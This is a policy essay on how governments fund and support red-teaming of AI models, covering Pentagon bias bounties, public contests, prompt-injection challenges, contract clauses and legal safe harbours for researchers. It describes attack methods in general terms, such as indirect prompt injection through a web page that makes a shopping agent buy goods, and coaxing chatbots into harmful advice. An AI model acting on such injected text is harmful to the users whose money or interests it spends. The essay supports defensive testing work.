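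There is no public record of a programme under section 1542. The Pentagon may have developed one without announcing it, or Congress may never have provided the money. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon* page lists the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps among the past partners in its software bounties. *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge* (Paganini, 2022) reported that a software bounty called Hack US paid $75,000 in rewards and $35,000 in bonuses in one week in July 2022.

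### The Pentagon's bias bounty

The Pentagon ran a bounty on a language model in early 2024, but it had planned this before section 1542 existed. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was already looking for companies to help run an AI bias bounty in July 2023, according to *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (Edwards, 2023).

The Pentagon's bounty opened on 29 January 2024 and was due to close on 27 February. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran it and divided $24,000 among participants according to a scoring rubric. The rules used a legal notion of bias, under which a model was biased if it treated a federally protected group, such as women or older people, disproportionately. Participants attacked an open-source chatbot with requests that someone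 in the department might plausibly make, such as choosing candidates for officer training.

The winner, a security researcher who blogs as securingdev, described two rounds in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round with prize money, most of which went to the top three. If all 35 places were filled, the Pentagon had at least 175 valid findings before the prize round began. The qualifying round was also a fairer test of skill than an application form, although people who found only four biases were not paid for their work.

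Judging was the main weakness. The winner, who submitted 150 findings, wrote that triagers rejected some because the model had hedged with words like "may" or "likely". They reproduced others, then reported that the client saw no bias, with no reason given. About a dozen accepted findings became "not applicable" after the winner asked the triagers to correct the priority rating. The winner was still grateful to the organisers, who had no established way to score such findings and later held a cordial meeting about the complaints. The organisers also changed some rules before the prize round to steer people towards the findings they wanted.

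The winner's own evidence shows why bias is hard to judge. In one test, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. At random, the chance of nine repeats of the first choice would be one in a billion. This proves only that the result is reproducible, because a model with little randomness repeats fair choices too. To show bias, a participant has to swap the candidates' sexes or names and see whether the choice changes. The winner did describe the right method, varying one factor while holding the others constant.

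Public accounts of the bounty do not report the total number of valid findings, the organisers' fees, or any repairs. Repairs may not have been the aim, since the department was testing a chatbot on imaginary tasks, not a system in service. It promised a second bias bounty soon afterwards. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reprints a Pentagon announcement that mentions an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, which could be either bounty.

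### Asking the people who will use the system

The Pentagon's next known exercise relied on volunteers. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised it for the CDAO, and more than 200 people took part, including doctors and other clinical staff from the military health system. They tested three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025) reported more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

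The exercise produced about four possible findings per participant. The Pentagon did not announce how many it had confirmed or what the exercise cost. The clinicians' time was presumably the largest expense, even if no prize money changed hands. If each of the 200 had spent five hours on the exercise at $100 an hour, their time would have been worth $100,000, or $125 per possible finding.

A doctor is more likely than a professional bug hunter to notice that a summary leaves out a symptom. Participants used fictional patients, which kept real medical records out of the exercise. The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers and to write a playbook for running similar tests elsewhere in the department. The benchmarks may be the most useful product, since the department can run them again on each new model.

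The Pentagon concealed the models' names during the test to prevent bias and did not reveal them afterwards, so a hospital using one of these models could not learn from the announcement whether its system had the problem. A public body that hides names during testing should reveal them once the suppliers have had time to fix the problems, unless there is a specific security reason not to.

### Paying for contests and helping to judge them

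Governments can also help outsiders test models that the state does not own. In May 2023, the Biden administration announced that major developers would submit their models to the public event at DEF CON that August. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares such events with Locked Shields, an annual NATO cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Red teaming language models often takes less technical knowledge than a cyber exercise, so a government can recruit from much more of the population.

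The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tried this in autumn 2024 with an online exercise open to anyone over 18 who lived in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Spoilers, like the bakery's recipes, are a harmless target for a public contest.

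Organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to an in-person event in October 2024, where they attacked office software from four suppliers. Using an easy public round to find people for a harder one is a sensible way for an agency to build a team.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a contest to find cultural bias in language models. Participants from nine countries tested the models in nine languages, online and in person. A developer's staff in California may test a model thoroughly in English and still miss an insulting stereotype in Thai. Singapore used the results to build new tests and identify areas that needed more work.

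Kennedy and colleagues argue that other countries could copy this approach, and that it would help smaller companies that cannot afford their own red teams. Several members of the group worked for Humane Intelligence, which organised all three exercises, or for the Singapore authority. Their short paper gives no success rates or costs, so it is better evidence that such exercises are possible than that they are worth the money.

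Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed expertise as well as its name. Its staff handled the appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge. The challenge also gave the institute a chance to recruit, and a month of successful attacks is probably better evidence of ability than a CV. Gray Swan offered the ten most successful participants fast-tracked interviews at the institute.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, joined the contest late as a co-judge. Gray Swan (2025) announced this on 2 April, four days before the contest closed. For the later contest on indirect prompt injection, CAISI helped design the analysis and arranged to receive attack data, which it planned to use to improve its own tests. It had already found Chinese DeepSeek models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

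That comparison is useful to buyers, but the government may have a conflict of interest. A foreign developer may not see it as a neutral judge if it wants its own country's companies to win. Automated checks and sharing the judging with another country both help with this.

### A hackathon and a much larger prize

In July 2025, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended another contest, a "hackathon initiative" in which the best people from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security would coordinate it together with CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners. The recommendation set no date, budget or prize and named no lead agency.

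There is no public sign that the hackathon took place. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations as not publicly verifiable as of 27 August 2026, and does not mention the hackathon. When five agencies share a project with no named leader or deadline, each can easily leave it to the others, so a future plan should name one agency and give it a budget.

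The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has offered far more money in its AI Cyber Challenge. The 2024 semifinals offered $14 million in prizes, and each winning team got $2 million, according to Arizona State University, whose hackers were among the winners. The health research agency ARPA-H added to the prize pool to help protect hospitals and medical devices.

Participants in this contest built AI systems that find and repair bugs in ordinary software. They did not have to make a generative model misbehave. The semifinal prizes were worth nearly 600 times the Pentagon's bias bounty, but the comparison is a little unfair because building such a system takes a team many months, while reporting a biased answer may take an afternoon.

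An advantage of DARPA's approach is that the finished tools can search other programs after the contest ends. According to DARPA, the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 others that nobody had planted. Such a tool could examine the shopping agent's payment software, but it would not be designed to detect that a polite sentence on a florist's page makes the agent buy tulips. A government that has paid for such tools therefore still needs another way to test the models themselves.

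### Writing testing into contracts

As large customers, governments can ask AI companies for things that members of the public can't, such as funding a contest to find failures in their models. In 2025, the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contest with $100,000 in prizes would cost 0.05% of the maximum value of one such contract, so a supplier would have little reason to object to the expense. It might still worry about what participants would find, which is a good reason to agree on the contest's terms before signing the contract.

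Section 1542's clause on contracts gave the Pentagon a basis for making suppliers allow outside tests, but buyers need more than permission. If a city buys a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim, the contract should require the supplier to provide a test copy, leave participants' accounts open, and repair serious failures within 30 days. It should also let the city warn other cities that use the same chatbot. As with the shopping agent, the supplier would need permission from any other company whose model the chatbot runs on.

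A Senate bill introduced in 2026 would use contracts to get more information out of large suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, with some further conditions. They would have to report:

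- who can access their models' weights, the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves;
- past evasions of their safeguards, and worrying things their models did without being asked;
- national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery;
- material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour, within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Vincent mentions no bounty among the requirements.

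The seven-day rule could discourage bounties, because a supplier that pays outsiders to find flaws will have more to report to the Pentagon than one that doesn't look. The deadline starts only once the supplier knows that a flaw is material, so a supplier that triages reports slowly would get more time. Pentagon officials should expect more reports from suppliers with active bounties and avoid treating a high count as a sign of a worse product. They could also start the deadline when the supplier receives a report, and make it longer to allow for checking.

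Military testing still depends heavily on pilot programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends standard safety thresholds for purchases, red teaming before deployment, and further tests after a model is in use. A bounty could supply new attacks for those tests. But without a rule for what happens when a model fails, the results may arrive after an agency has already committed to the product.

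Contracts also affect only companies that sell to the government. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models. A testing clause in those agreements would not have applied to Claude. The $100 million threshold in the Senate bill would also exempt most small suppliers, including some whose chatbots may be the least tested.

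### Requiring companies to accept outside testing

A legal requirement could reach companies that never bid for public contracts. So far, governments have mostly relied on companies' promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few had done so adequately, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged research on other kinds of unsafe behaviour.

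The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, goes further, although it is also voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it lists bug bounties as one optional way to track risks after release. It is firmer about independent evaluators, who should generally get free access to the models unless the company can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for careful testing, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. OpenAI's biological bounty offers participants much less, since it binds them to secrecy indefinitely.

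The White House accord of September 2026 is another set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Neither step is a bounty, but an auditor could usefully check how a company handles reports from the public.

The best argument for a mandate is that it would reach companies that don't run bounties, which were about 158 of the 264 that Piao and colleagues examined. A company that has never received a report about its chatbot may believe the chatbot has no problems, and customers usually can't tell whether it does. Klyman and colleagues also wrote that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

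Unfortunately, a law can't produce skilled participants as quickly as it can produce bounties. If all 264 companies had to run one and the number of participants stayed the same, the average programme would have 60% fewer of them. Small companies would also have to sort the worthless reports that exhausted curl's maintainers. And it is easy to satisfy the wording of a mandate with a token programme, as these examples suggest:

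| Requirement | A cheap way to comply | A rule that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Run a bounty | Offer $50 and exclude most failures | Publish the scope, the rewards and the number of paid reports |
| Answer every report | Send an automatic reply | Give a decision with reasons within 30 days |
| Repair confirmed flaws | Refuse to confirm the difficult ones | Let an outsider review a sample of rejections |
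| Permit good-faith testing | Permit it, then ban the account | Restore wrongly banned accounts within two days |

A law could also set a minimum reward, but this would probably do more harm than good. A minimum high enough to interest a specialist in biology would also attract thousands of poor reports about a bakery's chatbot. To avoid this, regulators would have to set different rates for different failures, and they would struggle to keep those rates up to date.

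Requiring a reporting channel makes more sense for most companies. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. A similar rule for AI companies would have covered the 96 that Piao and colleagues found had no channel. The law should cover harmful model behaviour as well as security flaws, or companies could keep rejecting the reports that people most want to send.

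Only the largest developers should have to do more. They could either run a properly funded bounty or use independent evaluators, and would have to publish enough about the results for outsiders to judge that choice. The better option depends on which failures a developer fears most, so requiring all of them to run a public bounty would waste some of their money.

### Protecting people who look for flaws

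Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to combine payment with legal protection. First, they proposed expanding the section 1542 bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security vulnerabilities. They read the existing law as limited to security, but its text does not define a bug, so the Pentagon might already have been able to include unsafe behaviour. Explicit wording would still help, because officials would no longer have to guess what they could pay for.

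Under their draft, the expanded programme would still depend on funding. The Pentagon would still be allowed, but not required, to carry it out, and could still adopt a model without using the bounty. The draft also did not define unsafe behaviour. A better version would set a date for the first tests, provide a specific sum, and require a public count of confirmed and repaired flaws.

The second part of Klyman and colleagues' proposal concerned the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media companies' data. They wanted to extend the bill's safe harbour for research on social media platforms to cover generative AI. They also wanted large AI companies to share data with researchers, which would make it easier to study the slow harms that a bounty misses.

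They dismissed the worry that more testing might be dangerous. Like Alex Rice of HackerOne, they argued that adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That argument is less convincing for attacks that take a skilled team weeks to find. They added that a safe harbour protects only research done under strict rules. Those rules could require anyone who finds a biological jailbreak to report it privately.

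HackerOne (2026) made a similar request to the British government in February, asking it to promote bounties, disclosure programmes and protection for good-faith AI research. HackerOne sells the first two, so it has a commercial interest in their promotion, but researchers could benefit from protection without using a platform. Protection also costs the government very little, whereas a bounty needs a budget every year. A government with no money for contests should therefore probably start by protecting researchers.

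### Who should pay

If public money pays for finding flaws in a commercial model, the developer gets free testing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). On this view, the developer should pay for finding flaws as well as fixing them, since it earns money from the model and can build the cost into its prices.

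Developers have too little reason to look for flaws they share with competitors. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models, and each company would save $20,000 by learning about it. Together they would save $200,000, but no single company would spend $50,000 to save $20,000. A government could pay for the search, or it could collect $5,000 from each company to fund it and share the result with all ten.

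Collecting the money from developers seems fairer when the flaws are in their products. If the six largest each paid $500,000 a year into a fund, it would cover about twelve contests the size of the shopping agent's, and developers would pay for repairs separately. A public body would choose the targets and publish the results, so a developer could not stop the fund from testing its weakest model. Developers would try to influence those choices, so the public body would need enough technical staff to judge their arguments.

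Taxpayers should pay for a bounty when the government is the user and the failures depend on how it uses the model. The developer of a general model cannot be expected to know how a military clinic writes its notes, and the clinic's own doctors are the right people to check the model's summaries of them. Public money also makes sense for testing in languages with too few customers to interest a large company, as in parts of Singapore's exercise. In both cases, the government should insist on owning the findings, or it may have to pay for the same discovery again when it changes supplier.
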